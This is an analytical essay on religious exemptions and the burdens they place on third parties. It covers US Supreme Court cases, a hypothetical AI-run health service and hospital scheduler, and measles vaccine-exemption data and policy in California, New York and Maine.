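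*Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools* (CBS News, 2026) judged from the justices' questions that the preschools would probably win, but the Court had not announced a decision by early December 2026. NACo (2026), which represents US counties, fears that even a small change to the test would bring challenges to rules on zoning, employment, tax and public health.

Colorado's position seems stronger than the parish allows. Giving priority to disabled children is an exception to treating all applicants alike, but identical treatment wasn't the purpose of the rule. If the purpose was to stop preschools from turning families away because of who they are, helping a disadvantaged group into preschool hardly undermines it. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether judges compare exceptions by their form or by the damage they do to the rule's aim, and the second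 comparison is more useful.

### What an AI system could borrow

Burden is the easiest test for an AI system to adopt, at least in cases like Sherbert's. The hospital scheduler can work out what a nurse would lose by refusing a procedure, such as pay or a promotion, without understanding her theology. *Mahmoud* would be much harder to apply. A chatbot that talks to a child every day influences her on many subjects, and if influence alone is a burden, her parents could object to almost anything it tells her.

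A machine might assess the government's interest better than a court. Burger had to guess what two years of high school would add, but the scheduler can draw up the rota with five nurses excused and again with fifty. Under *Sherbert*'s sensible rule about evidence, the hospital should have to find some false claims before it refuses everyone for fear of them. But the scheduler would be judging its own rule. A nurse should therefore be able to appeal to someone who neither built the system nor profits from it, just as Sherbert could appeal to judges who had not written South Carolina's benefits law.

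A capable AI looking for less restrictive means can nearly always think of another way to run a hospital, usually one that costs more. If any imaginable alternative were enough to defeat a rule, no rule would survive. The system would therefore need a limit on how much an alternative may cost, and someone willing to pay the extra cost.

Developers can also learn from the cases on exceptions. A company that lets business customers switch off one of its model's rules will struggle to convince a dissenting user that the rule is essential. It should record each exception, the reason for it, and the estimated damage, so that it can answer the next person who asks for one.

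The cases help least with judging sincerity, because judges have mostly avoided the question. Nobody challenged Sherbert's sincerity, Wisconsin conceded that the Amish were sincere, and the dispute over peyote was about the law. These famous cases therefore give developers almost no examples of judges telling real believers from pretenders.

An AI system could look for its own evidence of sincerity, but each kind has problems. A written statement used to take some effort, but any chatbot can now produce a moving one in seconds. A long record of living by a belief is more convincing, but requiring one would disadvantage converts like Sherbert, who had been an Adventist for only two years when the mill changed its hours. The system could compare a person's claim with their church's official teaching, but that would have hurt Eweida's case. It could also search a person's old messages for signs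 of doubt, but many people would rather do the procedure than allow that, and plenty of sincere believers have doubts.

Even an accurate system would wrongly refuse many people if most applicants were sincere. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exemption, 900 of them sincere, and the system judges 90 percent of each group correctly. It will refuse 90 of the 100 pretenders and 90 sincere people, so half of its refusals will be wrong. If a substitute burden, such as an extra night shift, deters 80 of the pretenders from applying and none of the sincere people, the system will refuse 18 pretenders and the same 90 sincere people, so five out of six refusals will be wrong. A hospital that already asks for a fair substitute would do better not to test sincerity.

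## Court cases on exemptions that cost other people

When South Carolina had to pay Adell Sherbert unemployment benefits, hardly anyone else noticed the cost. Other objectors have asked for exemptions that would leave a colleague working more Sundays or an employee without insurance. American judges have never settled how much an exemption may burden other people.

Lawyers call the problem third-party harm. Thomas Berg explains in *Religious Exemptions and Third-Party Harms* (2016), an article published by the Federalist Society, that it comes up in two ways. A government may cite harm to others as its compelling reason for refusing an exemption. Or an opponent may argue that an exemption the legislature has already granted violates the Establishment Clause because it harms others. That clause is the part of the First Amendment that stops governments from setting up or favouring a religion.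 If the argument succeeds, the exemption is void even though elected politicians wanted it.

### An Amish employer's taxes

Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed several other Amish people between 1970 and 1977 and paid no social security taxes for them. The Amish think it sinful not to look after their own elderly and needy, and Lee believed his faith forbade him to pay into social security or draw from it. The tax authorities billed him for more than $27,000. He paid $91, the amount due for one quarter of 1973, and sued to get it back.

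In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the US Supreme Court accepted that the Social Security tax burdened the religion of Lee, an Amish employer, but ruled against him. Chief Justice Burger, who had sided with the Amish in *Yoder* ten years earlier, was worried about everyone else in the scheme. It paid about $11 billion a month to 36 million people and could not survive on voluntary contributions. Burger also argued that if Lee could withhold this tax, a pacifist could withhold the share of her income tax that pays for war. He was worried about Lee's workers too, writing that exempting an employer "operates to impose the employer's religious faith on the employees".

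Neither worry fits Lee's case very well. His whole tax bill, spread over 36 million recipients, comes to less than a tenth of a cent each. His workers were Amish too, and he said he was defending their religious freedom as well as his own. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought exempting the Amish would probably save the scheme money, because they would give up benefits worth more than their taxes.

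The decision makes more sense as a ruling about the people who would have come after Lee. Stevens pointed out that if governments gave tax exemptions for religious reasons, everyone would have a financial motive to join the right sect. An exempt employer might also hire people who did want a pension. (Congress later passed an exemption for cases like Lee's.)

### A clothing manager's Sundays

Donald Thornton managed the men's and boys' clothing department of a Caldor store in Connecticut. After the state relaxed its Sunday closing laws, the chain began opening on Sundays and made its managers work every third or fourth one. Thornton, a Presbyterian, worked 31 Sundays in two years. In late 1979 he refused to work any more Sundays, relying on a state law that let every employee take off whatever day he observed as his Sabbath. Caldor offered him a transfer to Massachusetts or a demotion that,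 according to a Federalist Society case summary, would have cut his pay from $6.46 an hour to $3.50.

The Supreme Court struck down the state law by eight votes to one in *Estate of Thornton v. Caldor* (1985). The Court objected that the law ignored the interests of everyone except the Sabbath observer. It made no exception when much of a company's staff claimed the same day off, or when a schoolteacher's Sabbath fell on a Friday. Colleagues who had earned weekends off through seniority might have to give them up, and the law gave no rights to a colleague who wanted Sundays off because her husband was free only then.

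Nobody had measured these burdens. If four managers shared the Sundays and one dropped out, the other three would each work about 17 a year instead of 13. That is a real loss, but the law professor Christopher Lund points out in *Reconsidering Thornton v. Caldor* (2020) that the company would have chosen to impose it. Caldor already paid its unionised staff time and a half to work Sundays voluntarily, and it could have offered its managers the same. Lund calls the company's argument "hostage taking" because Caldor was in effect warning that it would punish Thornton's colleagues if it had to accommodate him.

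The Court should have asked why Caldor couldn't offer extra pay to volunteers who would cover Thornton's Sunday shifts. The law would still have been hard to defend, because it gave every manager the same absolute right not to work on their Sabbath, and extra pay might attract enough volunteers to cover for one manager but not for half the managers in the store.

### Prison budgets

Prisoners depend on the state for nearly everything, so their religious practice usually places a burden on somebody else. Congress passed a law in 2000 that lets prisons restrict religious practice only if they can show a compelling reason. Ohio officials argued that the law favoured religion. In *Cutter v. Wilkinson* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, but said that judges must take "adequate account of the burdens" on people who don't benefit from an exemption.

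The Court was judging the law as a whole, so it had no specific cost to consider. Barclay (2020), in *First Amendment "Harms"*, describes a later case in which a Muslim prisoner wanted to wear a kufi, a knitted skullcap. The prison authorities estimated that allowing religious headwear would cost $702,500 a year in staff time and other resources. They also worried that prisoners would hide weapons in the headwear and that guards would have to come within striking distance to search them.

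*Religious Exemptions, Third-Party Harms, and the Establishment Clause* (Lund 2016) argues that even large costs are not very troubling if enough people share them. Kosher meals in federal prisons may be expensive in total, but each taxpayer's share is tiny. This is right as long as taxpayers actually pay. If the legislature leaves the prison's budget unchanged and the governor takes the $702,500 out of medical care, the burden of the caps falls on sick prisoners, who can't go to another hospital.

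### Contraceptive insurance

Rules under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, required many employers' health plans to cover contraceptives at no charge to the employee. The Christian owners of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected to covering certain kinds. If they had dropped this cover, their female employees would have had to pay for those kinds themselves. Contraception is often cheap, but Berg notes that the best method for some women can cost considerably more.

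In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the Supreme Court avoided choosing between the owners and the employees. The government already had an arrangement for religious charities, under which the insurer covered contraceptives without involving the charity. The government calculated that this saved insurers money, because contraception costs less than pregnancy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that if the government extended the arrangement to companies like Hobby Lobby, the effect on their female employees would be "precisely zero".

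Six years later, in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania*, the Court upheld new rules that let almost any employer with a religious or moral objection drop contraceptive coverage, without requiring anyone to replace it. The government estimated that up to 126,400 people would lose that coverage. *Reframing the Harm*, a 2021 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that Justice Clarence Thomas dismissed this as a "policy concern" for Congress.

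The employer stops paying for contraceptives under both decisions. The cost to women differs because the earlier arrangement required an insurer to pay for them instead, and the later rules did not.

*Little Sisters* was mainly about whether government agencies had the power to make the new rules, so it didn't establish that harm to others never matters. *Reframing the Harm* predicts that the justices will still count some harms, such as racial discrimination, but not the loss of a benefit to which people have no constitutional right. That would be a bad way to decide which harms count, because a woman who can't afford the contraceptive she needs is just as badly off whether or not she has a constitutional right to it.

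### The mail on Sundays

Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, began delivering mail in rural Pennsylvania in 2012, when the job generally involved no Sunday work. The Postal Service then agreed to deliver Amazon's parcels on Sundays. Groff moved to a station with only seven employees to avoid Sunday deliveries, but they later began there too. For two busy months each year, the rest of the staff covered his Sundays, including the postmaster, who didn't normally deliver mail. Carriers from a regional hub covered his Sundays during the rest of the year. The Postal Service repeatedly disciplined Groff, and he resigned in 2019.

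US federal law requires employers to accommodate their workers' religion unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". Many lower courts had taken this to mean any cost that was more than trivial. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Effects on colleagues count only if they go on to affect the business.

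This puts the colleagues in a weak position. The Postal Service had more than 600,000 employees, so one man's absence on Sundays would barely affect its finances. But if seven people share the Sundays equally and one drops out, each of the other six has to work a sixth more of them. Those six can end up seeing much less of their families without any real harm to the business.

*In Groff v. DeJoy the Supreme Court Left a Key Question Unanswered*, by Andrew Strom, who works for a union, takes the colleagues' side. Strom reports that one colleague filed a formal grievance, and argues that the colleagues were defending their own day of rest, not attacking Groff's religion. Their union had negotiated the Sunday rota with the Postal Service, so Groff's exemption would have undone an agreement they had helped to make. Two justices wrote separately that hardship for colleagues can by itself count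 as hardship for the business.

Still, an employer has to prove the hardship. The Postal Service told the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that excusing Groff from Sunday work would mean overtime, burnout and dangerous deliveries after dark. In January 2025 the judge noted that it had produced no timecards or payslips to show any extra overtime, and that a postmaster had written in 2018 that skipping Groff caused no hardship. He ordered a trial. Gomez (2025) reports in *Justice Delivered for Postal Worker Forced Out Over His Religious Beliefs* that the two sides settled before it took place. The case therefore ended after six years without a finding on how much hardship Groff's Sunday absences caused.

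### Has anyone lost anything?

Whether an exemption leaves someone worse off depends on what her position is compared with, which lawyers call the baseline. Lund describes two baselines in the argument over Hobby Lobby. One side starts from the Affordable Care Act, which entitles employees to free contraceptives, so an exemption takes something away from them. The other side starts from the time before the Act, when employees had no such right, so an exemption leaves them where they were. Some lawyers also conclude that employees lose nothing, but they argue that the Act was always subject to the Religious Freedom Restoration Act and so never gave these employees an unconditional right. Lund thinks the dispute deserves attention but doesn't try to settle it. He assumes that harm to third parties matters and asks what should make it matter more or less.

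We can test the baselines on the imaginary region with its AI health service. Suppose the region starts requiring every employer to pay £300 a year per worker towards the service, and any worker whose employer doesn't pay must pay it herself. A baker from the community of 3,000 that rejects AI medicine has ten employees, four of whom are outsiders who want to use the AI. He asks to be excused from paying for them.

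| Baseline | What his exemption costs the four |
|---|---|
| The new law, without exemptions | £300 each |
| The time before the law | nothing |
| The new law, with exemptions built in | nothing |

If we judge what an exemption takes from other people by what they had before the law, we can excuse far too much. By that measure, a baker who refused to pay the minimum wage would take nothing from his staff, since they had no right to it before the law. A restaurant owner who refused to serve black customers because he thought integration was against God's will would also take nothing from them. The Supreme Court called a real claim of that kind "patently frivolous" in a footnote.

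If we measure harm against what the law requires, a government can create harms by passing new requirements. Alito's example in *Hobby Lobby* was a law making every supermarket sell alcohol for its customers' convenience. A Muslim grocer who asked for an exemption would then count as harming shoppers who wanted wine. The region could likewise order every bakery to install an AI health kiosk, then complain that the baker who refused was depriving his customers of it.

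Berg observes that each side accuses the other of begging the question, and thinks both accusations have some merit. A court has to decide whether the four have an unconditional right to the £300, so neither side can assume the answer.

A more useful comparison is between the four and the staff of the shop next door, who do similar work and don't have to find £300. Whatever date we start from, the four are worse off because of their employer's religion. That doesn't settle whether he should get his exemption, but it gives us reason to consider things like how much £300 matters to a part-time shop assistant. The region could also pay the £1,200 itself, at a little over a penny per resident, and then nobody would need to agree on a baseline.

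### Should a significant cost rule out an exemption?

Schragger, Schwartzman and Tebbe (2018) argue in *The Costs of Conscience* that when a government accommodates religious believers, it may not impose significant costs on identifiable third parties. The idea is appealing because religious freedom includes not having to support somebody else's religion, and a shop assistant who pays £300 so that her boss can live by his faith is, in a sense, supporting it. Some scholars compare such exemptions to the old taxes that made dissenters pay for an established church.

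Berg thinks the comparison is weak because an exemption frees someone from acting against his conscience, which a church tax didn't do. This is a good reason to treat the baker better than a bishop collecting taxes, but the shop assistant still loses £300.

The critics' best evidence is that almost everyone accepts many exemptions that harm other people. An injured woman may lose her lawsuit because a priest keeps a confession secret. In *Corporation of the Presiding Bishop v. Amos* (1987), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that lets religious organisations dismiss employees over their religion. Lund points out that the employees in that case lost their salaries and any insurance they had, which is far worse than losing part of their contraceptive cover. Secular rights can harm others too, because free speech protects hateful speakers and gun rights protect some dangerous owners.

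Barclay criticises the logic of the doctrine. John Stuart Mill held that a government may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others, but he didn't think every harm justified a restriction. If any harm is enough to defeat an exemption, the outcome depends on what counts as harm, and people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about exemptions. Barclay finds that judges forbid some harms outright, weigh others, and give a few no weight however severe they are. She would rather ask whether the benefit justifies the harm, whether an institution could avoid the harm by changing its practices, and whether people could share it more fairly.

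These replies are convincing against an absolute ban on harm, but Schragger and colleagues don't propose one. Kosher meals pass their test because no taxpayer bears a significant cost. Exempting a pacifist from the draft may pass too, since nobody can say in advance who will go in his place, although that person could be killed. The exemptions for the priest and the religious employer are harder to justify under the test. Berg defends the employer partly by arguing that people who choose to work for a religious organisation have implicitly agreed to its rules. That may be true of a minister, but it is much less plausible for a cleaner who took the only job she could find.

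Lund and Berg both treat the matter as one of degree. Berg would strike down an exemption only if its burden on others was significantly out of proportion to the burden it lifted from the believer. Lund would consider four things:

- **How bad the harm is.** One man sued over a noise law that exempted church bells, saying that the bells had wrecked his marriage.
- **How likely it is.** In custody disputes, fathers have argued that a mother who is a Jehovah's Witness might one day refuse a blood transfusion for their child. Judges have been unwilling to take a healthy child away from her for that reason.
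- **How much the exemption matters to the believer's religion.** A church choosing its own ministers has a stronger claim than a company choosing its insurance.
- **Whether the law already has secular exceptions.** About 34 million Americans worked for firms too small to have to provide insurance at all, which made it harder to argue that Hobby Lobby's exemption was intolerable.

Lund admits that this approach is less predictable than a rule, and it gives judges a lot of discretion. But it fits the decided cases better than any rule proposed so far.

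### Refusing to help other people

Thornton and Groff only wanted to keep their own Sabbath, while Hobby Lobby's owners objected to helping their employees get contraceptives. The law professors Douglas NeJaime and Reva Siegel call this second kind of objection a complicity claim. Samuels explains that a person making such a claim objects "to being made complicit in the assertedly sinful conduct of others".

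Claims of this kind tend to burden other people more. The person burdened is often the one whose behaviour the objector condemns, and usually doesn't share the objector's beliefs. NeJaime and Siegel, whom *Reframing the Harm* quotes, therefore emphasise "targeted harms" rather than inconvenience that falls on whoever is next on the rota.

The burden on others is also harder to remove. Caldor could have paid a volunteer to cover for Thornton, and Thornton would have had no reason to object. But the Little Sisters, an order of Catholic nuns, objected even to notifying the government that they were opting out, because this would lead to someone else providing the contraceptives. If an objector can block the substitute as well as the original duty, the employee may not get the benefit at all.

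There is also no obvious place to stop. Nearly all work helps somebody do something else. A payroll clerk helps her colleagues buy whatever they spend their wages on, and a taxpayer helps fund everything the government does, which worried Burger in *Lee*.

Suppose a pharmacist in the community of 3,000 refuses AI treatment for himself. Nobody else loses by that, but if he also refuses to dispense prescriptions written by an AI, most of his customers will have to go elsewhere. That might take five minutes in a town with several pharmacies, but it might take a sick pensioner half a day if his pharmacy is the only one in the valley. Berg would exempt small businesses from some duties of this sort if their customers have plenty of alternatives, but would not exempt businesses with market power. This seems right for the pharmacist, provided he puts up a sign so customers know before they reach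 the counter.

A refusal based on who the customer is does harm beyond limiting access. Alaska's supreme court ruled against a landlord who wouldn't rent to unmarried couples. It held that the state had an interest in preventing every such refusal, whether or not the couple could easily rent elsewhere, because such discrimination degrades people. Berg answers that the government can't normally restrict people's freedom just because the message they send is hurtful. But a landlord who turns a couple away has done more than express an opinion. The pharmacist has a stronger case here, because he objects to the machine that wrote the prescription and would treat every customer alike.

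Some complicity claims don't target anyone. *Religious Accommodations Under Title VII* (2026), a guide by the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, describes a hospital worker who refused a Covid vaccine because she believed taking it would make her complicit in abortion. Any harm from her refusal would have fallen on the people around her at the hospital.

### A human nurse in an AI-run emergency department

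Suppose the region's emergency department uses an AI to assess arriving patients and decide who needs a doctor first. The community wants a human nurse to assess its members. The department sees 200 patients a day, so about six will come from the community. At twenty minutes each, they need only two hours of a nurse's time a day, but a nurse has to be available day and night, which costs about £350,000 a year at £40 an hour.

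The region could pay for this in several ways:

| Who pays | How many people | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients, if the nurse comes off the wards | about 194 a day | longer waits, which could kill a few |
| All residents, through taxes | 100,000 | £3.50 a year |
| The community | 3,000 | £117 a year |
| Members who ask for the nurse | about 2,200 visits a year | £160 a visit |

The region should rule out moving a nurse from the wards, however sincere the community is. The move would appear to cost nothing in the accounts, as Groff's Sundays off did, but a man with chest pains would wait longer for treatment. He alone would bear a severe burden, without having been asked.

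Taxes spread the same cost so widely that no resident would have much to complain about, and residents can vote on the budget. But a vote on whether to pay for the nurse would leave the decision to the people who always outvote the community. The region could avoid this by agreeing in advance to fund any opt-out that costs each resident less than, for example, £5 a year in total. The majority would then have a say in the limit without judging each minority's request.

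The limit is per resident, not per objector, which matters because a limit per objector would exclude the smallest minorities first. A nurse has to be on duty all night whether 3,000 people might need her or only 300. For the smaller group, the cost is about £1,170 a member, which sounds extravagant, but each taxpayer still pays £3.50.

Charging the community £117 a head is also defensible. It follows from Patten's idea of fair shares, since the community is asking for something more expensive than other people get. The charge would be hard on a poor family with six children, which would owe over £900. Charging £160 a visit would be worse, because a mother without the money might keep a sick child at home.

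A state can choose among these because it can raise taxes. A company that runs the department for a fixed fee can't raise taxes, and will be tempted to recover the cost from its staff or patients, as Caldor threatened to do. The region should therefore settle who pays for opt-outs when it signs the contract, and make the company publish its waiting times. An AI that assesses every patient can record each wait to the minute, so the company would have no good reason to claim hardship in court without records, as the Postal Service did when it listed many hardships but produced no timecards.

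## Vaccine exemptions and the spread of disease

Vaccine exemptions can make other people ill, and charging exempt families a fee would not prevent that. By contrast, a government can compensate colleagues or taxpayers for most of the burden that other kinds of exemption place on them. Researchers have also measured vaccine exemptions better than any other opt-out, because American schools count exempt pupils every year and health departments count cases of measles and whooping cough.

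### How many people can safely refuse

Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. Estimates for measles usually run from 12 to 18, which makes it one of the most contagious diseases known. The share of people who need the vaccine follows in three steps:

1. If a share s of the population can still catch the disease, each case infects R0 × s others on average.
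2. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person, so s must be below 1/R0.
3. If a share c of people have had the vaccine and it works in a share e of them, then s = 1 − ce.

Combining the last two steps gives

c > (1 − 1/R0) / e.

With an R0 of 15 and a vaccine that works in 97 percent of people, the vaccinated share c has to be above 0.933/0.97, or about 96 percent, so just under 4 percent can go unvaccinated. That figure rises to 5.5 percent if R0 is 12 and falls to 2.6 percent if R0 is 18. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) asks for at least 95 percent coverage with two doses in every community.

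Exemptions start to put other people at risk even before vaccination coverage falls low enough for outbreaks to keep growing. If everyone has had the vaccine, a traveller who brings in measles leads to an average of about two cases, including her own. At 98 percent coverage the average is four cases, and at 97 percent it is nine. Below about 96 percent, an outbreak can keep growing until quarantine stops it or it runs out of people to infect. Above that level, a family with an exemption is a free rider on its neighbours' vaccinations but not much of a threat to them. The same exemption can be dangerous ten years later if coverage has fallen, though the family has done nothing different.

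### The same exemptions in fewer schools

The formula assumes that everyone mixes evenly. Take a state with 1,000 schools of 100 pupils each, where 3 percent of pupils are exempt and the rest are vaccinated. For simplicity, suppose pupils catch measles only from schoolmates.

| | Pupils vaccinated | Pupils each case infects at first |
|---|---|---|
| Three exempt pupils in every school | 97% | 0.9 |
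| Sixty schools with 30 exempt pupils each | 70% | 4.8 |
| The other 940 schools in that case | 98.7% | 0.6 |

The state would report an exemption rate of 3 percent whether the exempt pupils are spread out or concentrated, but if they are concentrated, sixty schools could each have a large outbreak.

Vaccination rates vary widely between schools. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) reports that in New York State outside New York City, 96.8 percent of pupils had all their required vaccines in 2018–19, but the average at nonpublic schools, counting each school equally, was 84.1 percent. *Outbreak of Pertussis in a School and Religious Community* (Matthias, Dusek and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 whooping cough outbreak at a Florida school that served a religious community averse to health care. Only 5 of the school's 34 kindergartners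 were fully immunised against the disease.

This complicates Christiano's argument about persistent minorities, under which only groups of significant size have a claim. Such groups often live, worship and go to school together, which makes them the most dangerous people to exempt. A lone objector in a well-vaccinated town is much safer to exempt but has no claim under the argument. Suppose the imaginary region's community of 3,000 refused a vaccine because an AI had designed it. They are only 3 percent of the population, within the limit for measles, but hardly anyone in their own school would be immune.

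### What the disease studies measured

*Health consequences of religious and philosophical exemptions from immunization laws* (1999) used national measles reports from 1985 to 1992 to compare exempt and vaccinated people aged 5 to 19. Exempt people were 35 times as likely to catch measles. *Individual and community risks of measles and pertussis associated with personal exemptions* (2000) made the same comparison for Colorado children from 1987 to 1998. It found that exempt children were 22 times as likely to catch measles and about 6 times as likely to catch whooping cough.

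Families choose exemptions, so exempt children may also differ from vaccinated children in how much they travel or how crowded their homes are. Doctors may be quicker to test a coughing child they know is unvaccinated. Those differences could inflate the ratios, but they are very unlikely to raise a ratio from 1 to 22. The ratios mostly show that the vaccines work, and that exempt children, who seldom made the choice themselves, bear most of the risk.

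The risk to everybody else is harder to measure. The 1999 study estimated it with a mathematical model, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about how much exempt and non-exempt people mix. In the model, doubling the number of exempt children increased measles among the non-exempt by 5.5 percent if the two groups mixed little and by 30.8 percent if they mixed a lot.

The Colorado study has more direct evidence. Among vaccinated children who caught measles in outbreaks, at least 11 percent caught it from an exempt child, though most may have caught it from someone else. In schools with whooping cough outbreaks, 4.3 percent of pupils were exempt, compared with 1.5 percent in other schools. Vaccinated children also caught both diseases more often in counties with more exemptions, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between counties. The measles result is uncertain,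 because its margin of error includes no effect.

States can also make exemptions harder to get. *Nonmedical exemptions to school immunization requirements* (2006) found that the exemption rate doubled between 1991 and 2004 in states with easy procedures, from 1.26 to 2.51 percent, but did not change significantly in states with harder ones. After adjusting for demographics, whooping cough was about 53 percent more common in the easy states, with a confidence interval of 10 to 114 percent. But legislators whose voters distrust vaccines are more likely to make exemptions easy, so the distrust may explain part of both results. State averages also can't show that the extra cases started with exempt children.

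KevinMD (2017), a medical blog, reports that waivers fell by 35 percent after Michigan began requiring parents to visit a health department in person to get one. The visit is a small burden that parents accept in place of vaccinating their child. Many of those who stopped getting waivers presumably had only a mild objection, or had signed the form because it was quicker than a trip to the clinic, although a few may have objected deeply but been unable to get time off work.

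A burden like this also spares officials from judging whether objectors are sincere. Philosophical exemptions spread in the 1990s because states wanted to avoid deciding which religious claims were genuine, according to a law professor cited in The Nation's Health, a public health newspaper.

### California closes one exit after another

A measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in December 2014 infected 131 Californians, according to *Convergence on Coercion*, a study of the politics of vaccine mandates. The state responded by ending exemptions for personal beliefs, including religious ones, starting in the 2016–17 school year, but it kept medical exemptions.

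Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues (2019), in *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions*, estimated the law's effect using a "synthetic California", a weighted mix of other states that had matched California before the law. Over the next two years, the share of kindergartners with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine rose 3.3 percentage points more in California than in the mix. Belief exemptions fell by 2.4 points and medical exemptions rose by 0.4. When the researchers ran the same test on the comparison states, only North Dakota showed a bigger rise in coverage.

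The law probably wasn't responsible for all of this. According to the California Department of Public Health's *2019-2020 Kindergarten Immunization Assessment*, schools had also become stricter about pupils they admitted provisionally with doses still due. Their share of kindergartners fell from 6.9 percent in 2014–15 to 1.7 percent five years later. In 2016–17 the state also began counting vaccines that partly exempt children had received, which raised reported coverage even though no more vaccines had been given.

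Some parents looked for doctors who would grant medical exemptions, and the share of kindergartners with one rose from 0.2 percent in 2015–16 to 0.7 percent in 2017–18 and 1.0 percent in 2019–20. According to MDedge, Salini Mohanty and colleagues interviewed 40 health officials from 35 of California's 61 health jurisdictions. AAFP's *Study Examines Fallout of California Vaccine Exemption Law* reports that the officials complained of doctors who advertised exemptions online for a fee, and of a "temporary" exemption that ran until 2030. One official could refuse to exempt a dog from rabies vaccination but could not refuse an exemption for a child.

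*Medical exemptions to mandatory vaccinations*, a paper mainly about Australia, notes that medical exemptions rose most in the Californian counties that previously had the most belief exemptions. Australian clinics also reported more requests after the government tightened its rules. According to CalMatters (2020), one San Diego paediatrician said she had written about 1,000 exemptions between 2016 and 2019. The state medical board put her on probation for gross negligence and unprofessional conduct. By 2022 the authorities had charged 27 doctors across the state with writing improper exemptions, Voice of San Diego reports. However, Correira and colleagues point out that the state's 2015 law let doctors consider family medical history, which is not a recognised reason to avoid a vaccine.

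A second law made medical exemptions harder to get. Since 2021, doctors have had to file each one in a state database. The North Bay Business Journal's *California disciplining doctors over questionable medical exemptions for vaccines* explains that officials review exemptions at schools with coverage below 95 percent and monitor any doctor who writes more than five a year. They report doctors with five rejections to a licensing board. By early October 2021, officials had rejected only 182 of that year's 4,149 exemptions. Yet permanent medical exemptions have since fallen to 0.1 percent of kindergartners, so the law seems to have worked mainly by making doctors more careful about signing exemptions.

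By then, more unvaccinated children were using another route. California has never applied the stricter rules to home schools or to public "independent study" programmes without classroom teaching, and pupils in special education keep their services whether or not they are vaccinated. The California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025* shows that this group has grown.

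| Kindergartners excused from a required vaccine | 2015–16 | 2019–20 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief exemption | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Permanent medical exemption | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Independent study, home school or special education | not a separate route | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Total | about 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

California excused 3.3 percent of its kindergartners from required vaccines in 2013–14 and 1.5 percent in the first year of the ban. After eight years of tighter rules, the share excused is about as large as it was before the rules were tightened. The share with every required vaccine has risen from about 90 to 94 percent, mainly because fewer pupils now start school with doses still due.

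The laws still achieved something. In 2024–25, 96.1 percent of Californian kindergartners had the MMR vaccine, compared with 92.5 percent nationally. Nearly three-quarters of the children in the last group were in independent study, so they don't share a classroom with other children. In El Dorado County, only 74 percent of kindergartners had every required vaccine, but the figure was almost 96 percent in classroom-based schools. California has partly replaced exemptions with schooling outside the classroom. Parents can still refuse vaccines, but their child can't attend class in person. The child will still meet other children at church and in the playground.

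It isn't clear how many families chose independent study to avoid vaccines, because these programmes also expanded during the pandemic. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found that the ban was not associated with more homeschooling up to 2020.

### New York and the Amish schools

New York ended its religious exemption in June 2019, after two large measles outbreaks. It gave pupils two weeks to start catching up on vaccinations, and soon defined medical exemptions much more tightly than California had. Correira and colleagues estimate that vaccination coverage rose by 0.9 percentage points at public schools and 5.5 at nonpublic ones, while medical exemptions fell slightly. Medical exemptions therefore don't have to replace religious ones if the state writes the medical rules carefully. But coverage is a share of enrolled pupils, so it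 would also rise if parents withdrew unvaccinated children. The last two years of data also fall in the pandemic.

Some Amish schools would not comply, and New York fined three of them a total of $118,000. In *Miller v. McDonald*, the Amish argued that the state was violating their religious freedom. A federal appeals court ruled against them in March 2025 because the law was neutral and generally applicable, as *Smith* requires. That December the Supreme Court set the ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*, without saying who should win.

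The Amish have a better case for exemption than most objectors in one respect, because they run their own schools and their children mix mainly with one another. A 2014 measles outbreak in Ohio infected 383 people, nearly all of them Amish. This separation protects outsiders fairly well but does not protect Amish children, who are the internal minority here. The court in *Yoder* never had to consider a risk to their health.

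### The United States loses its measles status

Exemptions among kindergartners have kept rising nationally, from 3.6 percent in 2024–25 to 4.2 percent in 2025–26, according to the CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (updated August 2026). The rate was above 5 percent in 24 states. MMR coverage was 92.4 percent nationally, and KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) reports that coverage was below 95 percent in over three-quarters of states.

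On 17 November 2026, PAHO withdrew the measles-elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) explains that a country loses this status when the same strain circulates for 12 months. By 12 November, the CDC had counted 5,412 cases in 2026, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025, and 591 of the patients had been hospitalized. Of the 2026 patients, 96 percent were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status.

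Exemptions explain only part of this. About 280,000 kindergartners had no proof of a full MMR course, but only 155,000 were exempt from one or more vaccines, so at least 125,000 were missing a dose or a document without an exemption. If schools had got those children vaccinated, national coverage would have been nearly 96 percent, close to the threshold. About two-fifths of the year's measles patients were 20 or older, and today's school rules don't apply to them. The imaginary region had the same problem when seasonal workers took up most of the spare room in its register of infections. A government should follow up with people who don't object to vaccination before it tells objectors that there is no room for them.

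### Maine and the Childs case

Maine's legislature ended the state's religious and philosophical vaccine exemptions in 2019, and more than 70 percent of voters backed the change in a 2020 referendum.

James Childs, whose son was due to start eighth grade in the town of Turner, challenged Maine's vaccine law in court. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that he accepts the state's power to require vaccines. He says his Christian faith forbids some of them because of a connection with abortion, and he argues that Maine can't refuse his son an exemption while it excuses other children on medical grounds. His son is now in a remote learning programme that Childs pays for.

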